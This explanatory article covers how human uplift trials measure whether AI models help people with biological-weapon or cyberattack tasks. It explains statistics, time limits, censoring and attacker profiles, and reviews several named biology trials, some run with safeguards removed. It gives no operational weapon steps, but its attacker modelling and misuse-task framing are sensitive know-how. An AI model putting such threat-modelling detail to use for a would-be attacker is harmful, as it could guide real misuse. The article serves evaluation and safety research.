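# How time limits and model access shape human uplift trials for biological and cyber misuse

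## What uplift trials measure and what they limit

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from the others and compare the results. In research on misuse, the tasks stand in for steps toward a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the comparison helps developers and governments judge whether a model would make a harmful project easier. Trials last hours or days, occasionally weeks, and the researchers choose the models. A real attacker could work for months and switch to a better model during that time.

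"Uplift" here means the improvement in people's performance that access to a model causes, compared with a stated baseline such as the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for these experiments, lists some other meanings. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defined the term in terms of harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, with no people in the comparison. Although the word implies a gain, a trial can also show that a model made no difference or worsened people's performance.

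### Why test people as well as models

Most testing for dangerous capabilities involves no human participants. Developers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory know-how. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. A high score doesn't show whether a beginner would ask the right question or notice a wrong answer. Models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason uplift trials are becoming more important.

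Developers also hire experts to probe a model for dangerous help, a practice known as red-teaming. This involves people using the model, but it usually lacks a comparison group, so it's hard to say how much the same experts would have managed with a search engine.

These tests support frontier safety policies, in which many developers commit to particular safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. The policies often refer to people. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Whether a model helps such a person depends on both the person and the model. The EU's AI Act also requires evaluations of the most capable models, and California and New York require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations.

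Even so, trials have been much rarer than automated tests. In a July 2025 table of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic. Cost is part of the reason, since testing each new model requires recruiting a new group of people.

### What random assignment does

If researchers compared people who already use AI for biology with people who don't, the AI users might do better because they are keener, younger or better trained. Researchers couldn't separate those differences from the effect of the model, because each participant has two possible results, one with the model and one without, and only one can be observed.

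Random assignment gets around this for groups, though not for individuals. Researchers randomly assign each participant to the model arm, which gets the model, or the control arm, which doesn't. Skill and motivation then differ between the arms only by luck, so the control arm shows roughly what the model arm would have done without the model. If the arms' results differ by more than luck would plausibly produce, access to the model is the likely cause. A small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used about the simplest possible design, giving one group ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other only the internet.

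An uplift trial measures the effect of being *given* a model. Someone in the model arm who barely uses the model normally still counts in that arm, because dropping light users would bring back the self-selection that randomization removed.

In a randomized controlled trial (RCT) of AI uplift, keeping the control arm from using the treatment is harder than in medicine. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. One noted that a patient in the control arm of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas a participant told to avoid chatbots can easily cheat. Participants also know which arm they are in, so their expectations about AI may change how hard they try. Researchers can hide the assignment from graders, but this only partly solves the problem.

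### How to read a result

Take an invented trial with 40 people in each arm and a task that each person either completes or doesn't.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model arm | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Control arm | 8 | 32 | 20% |

The risk ratio is the success rate in the model arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, which is 30%/20%, or 1.5. ("Risk" here means the chance of success. The term comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually an illness.) The risk difference is the model arm's rate minus the control arm's, or 10 percentage points. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they are 12/28, or about 0.43, in the model arm and 8/32, or 0.25, in the control arm. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 1.7.

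These measures can give very different impressions of the same result. If a model raises success from 1% to 2%, the risk ratio is 2 and the risk difference is one percentage point. If it raises success from 40% to 80%, the risk ratio is still 2, but the risk difference is 40 points and the odds ratio is 6. Readers given only the risk ratio can't tell these cases apart, and those who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect when success is common.

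None of the figures is exact, because another 80 people would have produced slightly different counts. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For a risk ratio the usual approximation works on logarithms:

standard error = √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/8 − 1/40) ≈ 0.398

interval = exp(ln 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.398) ≈ 0.69 to 3.27

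So the invented trial's results are compatible with a model that cuts success by nearly a third and with one that more than triples it. A risk ratio of 1, which means no effect, lies well inside the interval. With 400 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 1.17 to 1.92 and exclude 1.

This matters because misuse trials are often small and success in them is often rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which the main risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to show that the models didn't help. Trials that score written plans can have a similar problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial with ten people in each arm in which 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, so any difference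 between the averages came from three people's scores.

### The limits every trial sets

Two of the limits concern time. Contact hours are the hours in which a participant can work on the task with the assigned tools. The calendar window is the time from the start of the trial to its deadline. The laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 contact hours, in a window of eight weeks. Trials with the same contact hours can be different tests if their windows differ. Compared with 16 hours across two days, 16 hours across a month of evenings gives participants more time to think about a problem between sessions and, in a laboratory, gives cells time to grow.

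A usage allowance is any limit on prompts, tools, hours of model access or tokens. Tokens are the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, that providers use to measure model use. An allowance can be generous in one respect and tight in another. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants could switch freely among models from three companies, but only during sessions, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home.

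A trial run before a model's release has to use a snapshot, a single saved version that may differ from the one the public eventually gets. If a trial uses a public model, the provider may change the model while the trial is running. Researchers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Some use a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained or configured not to refuse, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. A trial with safeguards on measures the model and its safeguards together, so its results are not interchangeable with those from a helpful-only model.

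The tools allowed to the control arm are a less obvious limit, but they set the baseline from which researchers measure uplift. Trials commonly give the control arm access to the internet without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, defines material uplift against what an adversary could achieve with other publicly available research or tools, such as ordinary search and community forums. But search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page, and capable models are free to download. Some researchers try to limit the control arm to the online resources available in 2023.

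The Beam trial instead gave its control arm a rival AI model, Kimi K3. This comparison can indicate whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get, but not how far either model improves on a search engine. Using only this kind of baseline creates what one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model may add little to the last one while the total help available keeps growing.

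### The attacker behind the limits

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals and domain experts instead. How well these participants represent an attacker depends on which attacker the trial is about, and developers are often vague about who that is. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic's policy refers to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and also to "relatively small teams". Amazon's refers to someone who is not a subject-matter expert. Several policies describe no attacker at all. For cyberattacks, Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, gave an unusually specific description that trial designers can work from: a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing.

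Most of these people would not face the trial's limits. A novice with a grievance can work evenings and weekends, and can pause the project and return to it. A trained individual can switch from a failing approach to another, while a trial may provide equipment for only one. A small team can divide the work. All of them can use several models at once, pay for more access and move to a newer model the day it is released. They can also get better at using the models. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

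Patient attackers aren't always well funded. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and a long time horizon. Such an attacker is hard to imitate in a two-day trial.

Six months, or about 26 weeks, is 1,040 hours of work at 40 hours a week. The table compares this with the 16 hours of some of Anthropic's planning trials and the 156 hours of the laboratory trial. It also includes a part-time attacker and a team of three.

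| Attacker, over six months | Hours | Multiple of a 16-hour trial | Multiple of a 156-hour trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 10 hours a week | 260 | 16 | 1.7 |
| One person, 40 hours a week | 1,040 | 65 | 6.7 |
| Three people, 40 hours a week each | 3,120 | 195 | 20 |

The part-time row shows that the laboratory trial was not especially short compared with the time available to an attacker with a day job, which may be the more realistic case for a lone novice. The ratios are different again in calendar time, since six months is a little over three times an eight-week window but about 90 times a two-day one. All of these ratios compare only time, so they don't justify multiplying an uplift figure by 65.

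### Burdens that trials remove

Attackers also have problems that participants don't. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they list the omission of setup and acquisition as a limitation of the study. A real attacker would have to find a place to work, obtain the materials without alerting a supplier, pay for everything and keep the project secret for months, which would take up some of the 1,040 hours.

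These burdens matter more for some attackers than for others. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes lone actors as gaining mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, while still lacking expertise and struggling with physical execution. Organized groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders already have ways around access controls. Experts also disagree about which barriers are real. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so novices' inexperience protects less than many people assume.

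These limits bias the results in different directions. A ready-made laboratory makes both arms more likely to succeed than an attacker starting from nothing, and it means the trial can't measure any help a model could give with the setup. Switching off safeguards overstates the help available to an attacker whose model would refuse requests, but not to one with a downloaded model that never refuses. A tight usage allowance restricts only the model arm, so it tends to make uplift look smaller. The effect of a deadline is less predictable because it stops both arms, and the control arm would also have got further with six months.

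## How a time limit changes the measured effect

When a trial stops, everyone who hasn't finished counts as a failure. With another month, some of those people in both arms would have succeeded, and the risk ratio would have been different. The same model, given to the same people for the same task, can therefore have a different measured uplift at 16 hours than at 1,040 hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes the study period in its template for reporting a result, so the time limit is part of the claim.

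### Success over time

A cumulative success curve plots the share of participants in a trial arm who have succeeded by each hour. It starts at zero and never falls. The reported success rates are usually the heights of the two arms' curves at the deadline, so the risk ratio and risk difference compare the arms only at that moment.

*Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives an example of how a risk ratio at a fixed time can miss a difference in speed. Researchers follow six smokers and six non-smokers for a year, and one person in each group dies, the smoker after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. The one-year risk ratio is 1, although the smoker died much sooner. Similarly, if everyone in an uplift trial finished before the deadline, the risk ratio would be 1 even if the model arm had needed half the time.

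Someone who is still working at the deadline might have succeeded the next day, or never. Researchers know only that this person's time to success is longer than the trial. This loss of information is called censoring, and it also happens when someone leaves early. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a success curve from such data, counts a person who leaves at hour 50 among those still trying until then and ignores them afterwards. This works if the people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. If people leave because they are stuck, the curve will overstate the success rate.

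In the eight-week laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. For the main comparison, Hong and colleagues kept them in their trial arms and counted whatever they had achieved. For the analysis of time to success, they treated dropouts as censored, which estimates what would have happened if everyone had stayed. Both methods are reasonable, but they estimate different effects.

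Censoring also makes it impossible to calculate an ordinary average time to success, because some of the times are unknown. Restricted mean survival time gets around this by capping every time at a chosen horizon. With a horizon of 156 hours, a person who succeeds at hour 40 contributes 40, and a person who hasn't succeeded contributes 156. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define the measure as the average of these capped times:

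restricted mean = average of min(T, τ) = area under S(t) from 0 to τ

Here T is a person's time to success, τ is the horizon and S(t) is the share of the arm that has not succeeded by time t. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often death and people "survive" until it happens. In an uplift trial the event is success, so a shorter restricted mean is better for the participant. The difference between the arms' restricted means is the average number of hours the model saved within the horizon. This difference also depends on the horizon, and Royston and Parmar recommend stating the chosen horizon and trying others.

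### A constant chance of success

Take an invented task on which people without a model succeed at a constant rate of 0.001 per hour. This means that anyone still trying has about a one in a thousand chance of finishing in the next hour. The model doubles the rate to 0.002. By hour t, the shares that have succeeded are:

control arm: 1 − e^(−0.001t)

model arm: 1 − e^(−0.002t)

| Trial stops at | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Average hours saved |
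|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.98 | 1.6 points | 0.1 |
| 156 hours | 14% | 27% | 1.86 | 12 points | 10 |
| 693 hours | 50% | 75% | 1.50 | 25 points | 125 |
| 1,040 hours | 65% | 88% | 1.35 | 23 points | 209 |
| 3,120 hours | 96% | 99.8% | 1.04 | 4 points | 457 |

(The differences come from the unrounded shares.)

The model doubles the hourly rate in every row. The risk ratio still falls with longer time limits because the model arm has fewer people left to finish the task, so the control arm catches up. With a doubled rate, the risk ratio equals one plus the share of the control arm that has not yet succeeded, so it is close to 2 when almost nobody has finished and approaches 1 as everybody does. The risk difference equals the control arm's success rate multiplied by its failure rate, so it peaks at 25 percentage points when half the control arm has succeeded, near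 693 hours.

The odds ratio moves the other way, rising from 2.02 at 16 hours to 2.17 at 156 hours and 3.83 at 1,040 hours. Depending on the measure, researchers could report from the same two curves that uplift shrinks with time, that it grows, or that it grows and then shrinks.

For judging misuse, the risk difference is arguably the most useful of the three measures because it shows how many more people would succeed with the model. If 1,000 people each tried this task, the model would add about 16 successes in 16 hours and about 229 in 1,040 hours. A longer trial can therefore show a smaller ratio but a much larger absolute gain, so a falling ratio is not a reason for reassurance.

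Why not report the doubled rate itself, since it is the same at every deadline? Medical researchers often do this. They call the ratio of the rates a hazard ratio, and *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating deaths from a risk factor, gives the formula for converting it into a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (1 − e^(−hλ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

where λ is the control arm's rate over the whole period and h is the hazard ratio. The two ratios nearly agree when success is rare and separate as it becomes common. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, give an invented cancer trial in which treatment halves a yearly risk of 5%. After five years the risk ratio is 0.53, not 0.50.

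A single hazard ratio is a fair summary only if the AI model multiplies the rate by the same factor throughout. Royston and Parmar give the counterexample of surgery that raises the short-term risk of death but benefits the patients who survive it. One ratio can't describe both periods, and the ratio researchers calculate will depend on how long they follow the patients. Help from an AI model could easily vary over a project too.

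### Five steps in a row

Few projects of concern consist of a single step. If the invented task instead has five steps that people must complete in order, and each step takes 200 hours on average without the model and 100 with it, the whole task still averages 1,000 hours in the control arm and 500 in the model arm.

| Trial stops at | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | about 3 in 100 million | about 8 in 10 million | 30 |
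| 156 hours | 0.13% | 2.2% | 17 |
| 693 hours | 27% | 82% | 3.1 |
| 1,040 hours | 59% | 98% | 1.6 |

In a short trial, a participant succeeds only if all five steps go unusually fast. The chance of this is roughly (rate × time)⁵ / 120, so doubling the rate multiplies that chance by 2⁵, or 32. The risk ratio approaches 32 as the time limit shrinks toward zero.

No trial would detect the ratio of 30, because both arms would score zero. Even at 156 hours, a trial with 75 people per arm, which is larger than most in this field, would produce an average of only 1.6 successes with the model and 0.1 without. Roughly one such trial in six would record no success in either arm. To reach the usual threshold of statistical significance in a one-sided test, the model arm would need at least five successes and the control arm none. The chance of that is about 2%, so the trial would nearly always miss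 a seventeenfold effect.

Counting completed steps recovers much of the lost information. By 156 hours, 79% of the model arm and 54% of the control arm would have finished the first step, a difference that a trial with 75 people per arm would usually detect. Hong and colleagues broke their laboratory tasks into steps for this reason. But if the model speeds up the first four steps and is useless on the fifth, the step counts will show a large benefit even though the fifth step still holds everyone up. Early progress is good evidence about the whole project only if the model has a similar effect on the later steps.

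### Practice, fatigue and waiting

People may also get better at using a model with practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices up to 13 hours per task and found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. The novices were evidently not using the models as effectively as they could have, so they had room to improve.

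When users get better with practice, the risk ratio can rise before it falls. If the model in the constant-rate example gives no help at first, but its users' rate rises steadily until it doubles after 100 hours, the risk ratio is 1.08 at 16 hours, 1.60 at 156 and 1.34 at 1,040. A two-day trial would find almost no effect and would underestimate both the later risk ratio and the later absolute gain.

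Time spent with a model may not by itself teach people to use it well. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models before it began, and those with model access found the models less helpful in week eight than in week two. People who used the models more didn't clearly do better at growing cells, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

If fatigue slows both arms equally, a long trial contains fewer useful hours than scheduled, and progress levels off in both arms. But access to a model may change how long people keep going. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people skipped fewer problems than the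 control group while they had the assistant, but more after they lost it (20% against 11%). Exclusions had been uneven between the groups, so the researchers ran a second experiment that corrected this. The gap in skipping shrank to 10% against 7%, which could be due to chance, but people who had lost the assistant still solved fewer problems (71% against 77%).

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence about projects that last months, but they do suggest that it matters whether help continues. An attacker with constant access to a model might persist longer than one without a model, while someone whose access ends halfway could be worse off than if they had learned to work without one.

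Paid trials are a poor way to measure whether a model keeps people from quitting. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and average attendance was 37 of 39 sessions. Participants in the two arms also rated their effort and frustration similarly throughout. A novice working alone has no hourly wage or timetable, so a model's help in keeping people from quitting would matter more outside the trial than in it.

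Some tasks also have a minimum duration because they include waiting that a model can't shorten, such as the time cells take to grow. Suppose a task requires 20 days of waiting and 10 days of work, and the model cuts the work to 5 days. The control arm then needs 30 days and the model arm 25. If everyone works at this pace, nobody succeeds in a 24-day trial, only the model arm succeeds in a 28-day trial, and everyone succeeds in a 31-day trial. Real people vary, so success rates would change more gradually with the time limit, but a limit near the minimum duration can still determine the result.

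Waiting also limits how often participants can retry a task. An eight-week window allows only two full attempts at a task that takes four weeks. Tasks within one trial can have different time limits. The last of the laboratory tasks opened at session 23, leaving 17 of the 39 sessions for it.

### Speeding people up and enabling them

In all of these examples everyone would finish eventually, so the model only saves time. A model might instead enable people to succeed who never would without it. The next table compares these two effects. The speeding-up columns repeat the constant-rate example. In the enabling columns, only 40% of people could ever do the task without the model, and 80% could with it. Those who can do it succeed at a rate of 0.0025 per hour in either arm.

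| Trial stops at | Speeding up: control | Speeding up: model | Enabling: control | Enabling: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 156 hours | 14% | 27% | 13% | 26% |
| 1,040 hours | 65% | 88% | 37% | 74% |
| 3,120 hours | 96% | 99.8% | 40% | 80% |

A model may only speed people up, or it may enable people to succeed who otherwise could not. These two kinds of help look identical at 16 hours, and no trial of realistic size could tell them apart at 156 hours. With more time, the control arm catches up and the gap closes if the model only speeds people up. If the model enables people, the gap stays at 40 points and the risk ratio stays at 2.

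Cancer researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug cures patients or only delays a relapse. Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, use a mixture cure model, which has one part for whether a person will ever have the event and another for how soon it happens to those who will. In an uplift trial, the "cured" patients are like the participants who would never succeed.

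The distinction between saving time and making success possible is less clear once people can give up. Suppose that people in both arms quit at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and that the model's only effect is to double the rate of success from 0.001 to 0.002 per hour. Half the control arm eventually succeeds, compared with two-thirds of the arm with the model. This gap of 17 points remains however long the trial runs, because people who quit can't succeed later. Saving time can therefore make a project possible for an attacker with limited patience or money.

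This is also why researchers shouldn't treat everyone who gives up as censored. Putter and Andersen (2026) make the equivalent point in *No cure for cure models*, using data on 1,406 leukaemia patients, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. Older patients were more likely to die before relapsing, so an analysis that censored the deaths made them appear somewhat more likely to be cured. Quitting in an uplift trial is like death without relapse in this example, and researchers should plot it as a separate curve.

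### Telling the cases apart

If both curves start flat, this suggests that the task has several steps or a minimum duration. Step records can show which, because participants held up by a minimum duration will have finished the work and be waiting, while those working through several steps will be spread along the sequence. A gap that opens late suggests practice, but it could also mean that the model helps most with later stages. Researchers can check by randomly giving some of the model arm extra practice before the trial. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best guesses at regular intervals, partly to see when the models stopped providing further benefit. To detect fatigue, researchers can record the number of attempts per session and when and why people quit.

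Comparing the success rates of people still working at, say, week six is an unreliable way to look for these changes, because the groups being compared are no longer random. The most able participants finish first and leave the pool, and they leave faster with a helpful model. Suppose half of the participants succeed at a rate of 0.005 per hour and the other half at 0.0005, and the model doubles both rates. By hour 500, the remaining model users succeed at only 1.18 times the control arm's rate, because nearly all the able ones have left. The model's help appears to be wearing off, even though it still doubles each person's rate. Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing whole curves, or differences at stated times, because these keep everyone in the comparison.

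Speeding up and enabling are the hardest pair to separate. One direct test is to give the control arm extra time. If the model only doubles the speed of the work, the control arm at 2,080 hours should match the model arm at 1,040, and this holds for the five-step task as well as the constant-rate one. In the enabling example the control arm would reach only 40% by then, against the model arm's 74%. (Fixed waiting spoils the match, because it takes equally long in both arms.)

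Without such a test, researchers have to look for a control curve that levels off well below the model arm's, but a plateau can mislead. Putter and Andersen simulated two groups of 2,500 patients in which everyone would eventually have the event, in waves. The curves levelled off with 55–60% still free of the event, and standard statistical tests indicated that the plateau was real and the follow-up long enough. Longer follow-up produced another false plateau near 25%. An attacker's progress could also come in waves, for instance if a better model appeared after the attacker had been stuck for months.

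Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, call follow-up practically sufficient when only a very small share, such as 1%, of the people who will ever have the event have yet to have it. The enabling example would meet that standard after about 1,842 hours, nearly 12 times the length of the laboratory trial. Their test for sufficient follow-up assumes that events are becoming steadily rarer as the study ends. In the five-step example, events are still becoming more frequent at 156 hours, so researchers could not use the test for a trial of that length. Fitting a curve and extending it past the deadline does not solve the problem, because at 156 hours the speeding-up and enabling curves fit the same data almost equally well.

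## Biology planning trials that last hours or days

Most uplift trials in biology ask participants for written work, such as an attack plan, a laboratory protocol or the answer to a question. Participants don't have to wait for cells to grow, so researchers can finish a trial in a day or two. Few of the plans are good enough to count as successes, so graders usually score them on a scale. Everyone has something to hand in at the deadline, but researchers don't know how much each arm's work would have improved with more time.

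### The first trials

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran one of the earliest trials, at RAND, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams of three played a non-state group planning an attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Each person could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks, the longest limit of any trial in this section. Experts graded the plans for biological and operational feasibility and judged none of them workable. The teams with models did not score significantly better than those with only the internet.

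That result was weak evidence that the models didn't help. With four control teams and eight model teams, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is nearly two standard deviations, or nearly twice the typical spread of scores between teams. Long trials are expensive, and RAND's had very few teams.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. Participants had about five hours for five written tasks covering an attack from the first idea to the release of the agent. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the PhDs and 0.25 among the students. Neither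 gain was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, although the PhDs' gain would have been without that adjustment.

Comparing the two trials can't establish whether 80 hours makes more difference than five, because their tasks, participants and graders differed. Both also tested models from 2023, which were far weaker than today's, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

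Anthropic's 2025 trials used newer models and found larger effects. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the model group also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

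Anthropic published the results for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 in the model's system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer releases with a new model. Plans scored an average of 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold uplift. Zhang and colleagues note that the finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections.

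The 2.53 is a ratio of average scores, so it doesn't mean that two and a half times as many people would succeed. The control arm's score also limits how high the ratio can go. When the control arm scores 25%, even perfect plans in the model arm would give a ratio of only 4. If another month had raised the control arm's score to 50%, the ratio could not have exceeded 2. The meaning of any threshold a developer sets for such a ratio therefore depends on the length of the trial.

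### Up to 13 hours, with a best guess every 30 minutes

None of these trials shows how the gap between the arms developed before the deadline. Zhang and colleagues from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI collected this information in their February 2026 study of biology novices.

The researchers used eight sets of questions and tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and film answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to an arm with models or one without, and most of them did one long coding task. Participants in the model arm could use several companies' models together. Participants paused a timer during breaks, so the time limits counted only the hours they spent working.

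Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a smaller but still large factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

The study's limit of "up to 13 hours" applied to one task. Of the 210 questions and tasks, 168 had a 90-minute limit. The table gives average scores for some of them.

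| Task | Time limit | Control arm | Model arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The longest task is the only one of the eight sets on which the model arm did not do better, and the difference there was not statistically significant. This is little evidence about the effect of time, because the task was also unusual in that the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. Measuring the effect of time requires following the same people on the same task.

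Participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it every 30 minutes, so scores could be compared over time. The model arm was already ahead at the first checkpoint. On most task sets, the gap then widened as the model arm's scores rose and the control arm's stayed roughly flat. On questions with several correct options, the model arm's answers were closer to the correct set at every checkpoint.

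If the researchers had stopped everyone after 30 minutes, they would have underestimated uplift for these novices on most of these tasks. The risk ratio and the difference both grew with time because the control participants weren't catching up, unlike the control arm in the earlier example with a constant chance of success, where the ratio fell.

The curves don't show whether the gap would have kept growing after 90 minutes, partly because people stopped when their time ran out or when they decided that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. A novice with a search engine and a hard virology question may reasonably give up after an hour. Most of those answering the written questions were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to continue. Someone with a strong motive and six months could take an introductory course and come back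 to the question. A control curve can be flat for 90 minutes because the person will never be able to answer or because they need three months with a textbook first, and these two cases have very different implications for what a patient attacker could do.

The stopping rule can also distort the curves if researchers average only the people still working at each checkpoint. They can keep everyone in the comparison by carrying each person's last answer forward.

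Long-Form Virology was the exception to the rising curves, with the model arm's scores falling slightly. The fall may reflect the structure of the task rather than long use of a model leading people astray. Participants spent up to two hours reading and then did six different parts in order, so later scores came partly from different questions. The arms tied on the first part, the model arm did better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth. With about 15 people on the whole task, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

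Time limits also affect the study's comparison between novices and experts. Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. The models probably account for much of the novices' performance, since novices without them scored 5.1% with the same 90-minute limit. But the comparison can't show that novices with models would beat experts who had equal time.

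### Sixteen hours to write a virus protocol

Anthropic ran a longer and harder planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited set of partners in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the task as writing a complete laboratory protocol for producing a challenging virus. The method was already in the scientific literature, and the participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence.

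Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole procedure fail, however good the rest of the protocol was. Anthropic had decided in advance to regard the result as notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

| Model | People | Contact hours | Calendar window | Average critical failures |
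|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 16 | 4 days | 5.6 |

There was also a control arm of six people with only the internet, and the Opus 4.5 trial had its own control arm of 11. The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best with Opus 4.6. (Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0.)

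Surprisingly, participants did better with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, Opus 4.6. One possible reason is that the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. Everyone had 16 contact hours, but that group could spread them over four days, at four hours a day, while the others had three days and had to average more than five hours. The longer schedule made each day less tiring and gave the group one more night to notice mistakes. Anthropic warns that some of the differences may reflect the trial conditions.

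This is a confound, a second difference between the groups whose effect the comparison can't separate from the model's. If the extra day prevented one critical failure per person, then with equal time Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would have tied at 6.6 critical failures, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 would have been 2.3 instead of 1.3. If the day made no difference, the original gaps stand. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 avoids the problem because both groups had three days.

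Chance is another candidate. If individual protocols vary with a standard deviation of two critical failures, which is only a guess, the standard error of a difference between groups of 12 and 10 is:

2 × √(1/12 + 1/10) ≈ 0.86

Mythos Preview's lead of 2.3 over Opus 4.6 is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead of 1.3 over Opus 4.5 is only 1.5 standard errors, and the gap of 1.0 between the two Opus models is about 1.1. Chance alone could explain these two smaller gaps, although the extra day may have contributed.

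The separate control arms offer a partial remedy. If each control arm had the same window as its model arm, researchers could compare each model with its own control and then compare the two gaps. An extra day that helped both arms equally would cancel out. But this brings in the random variation of four groups, one of which had six people:

2 × √(1/12 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/11) ≈ 1.33

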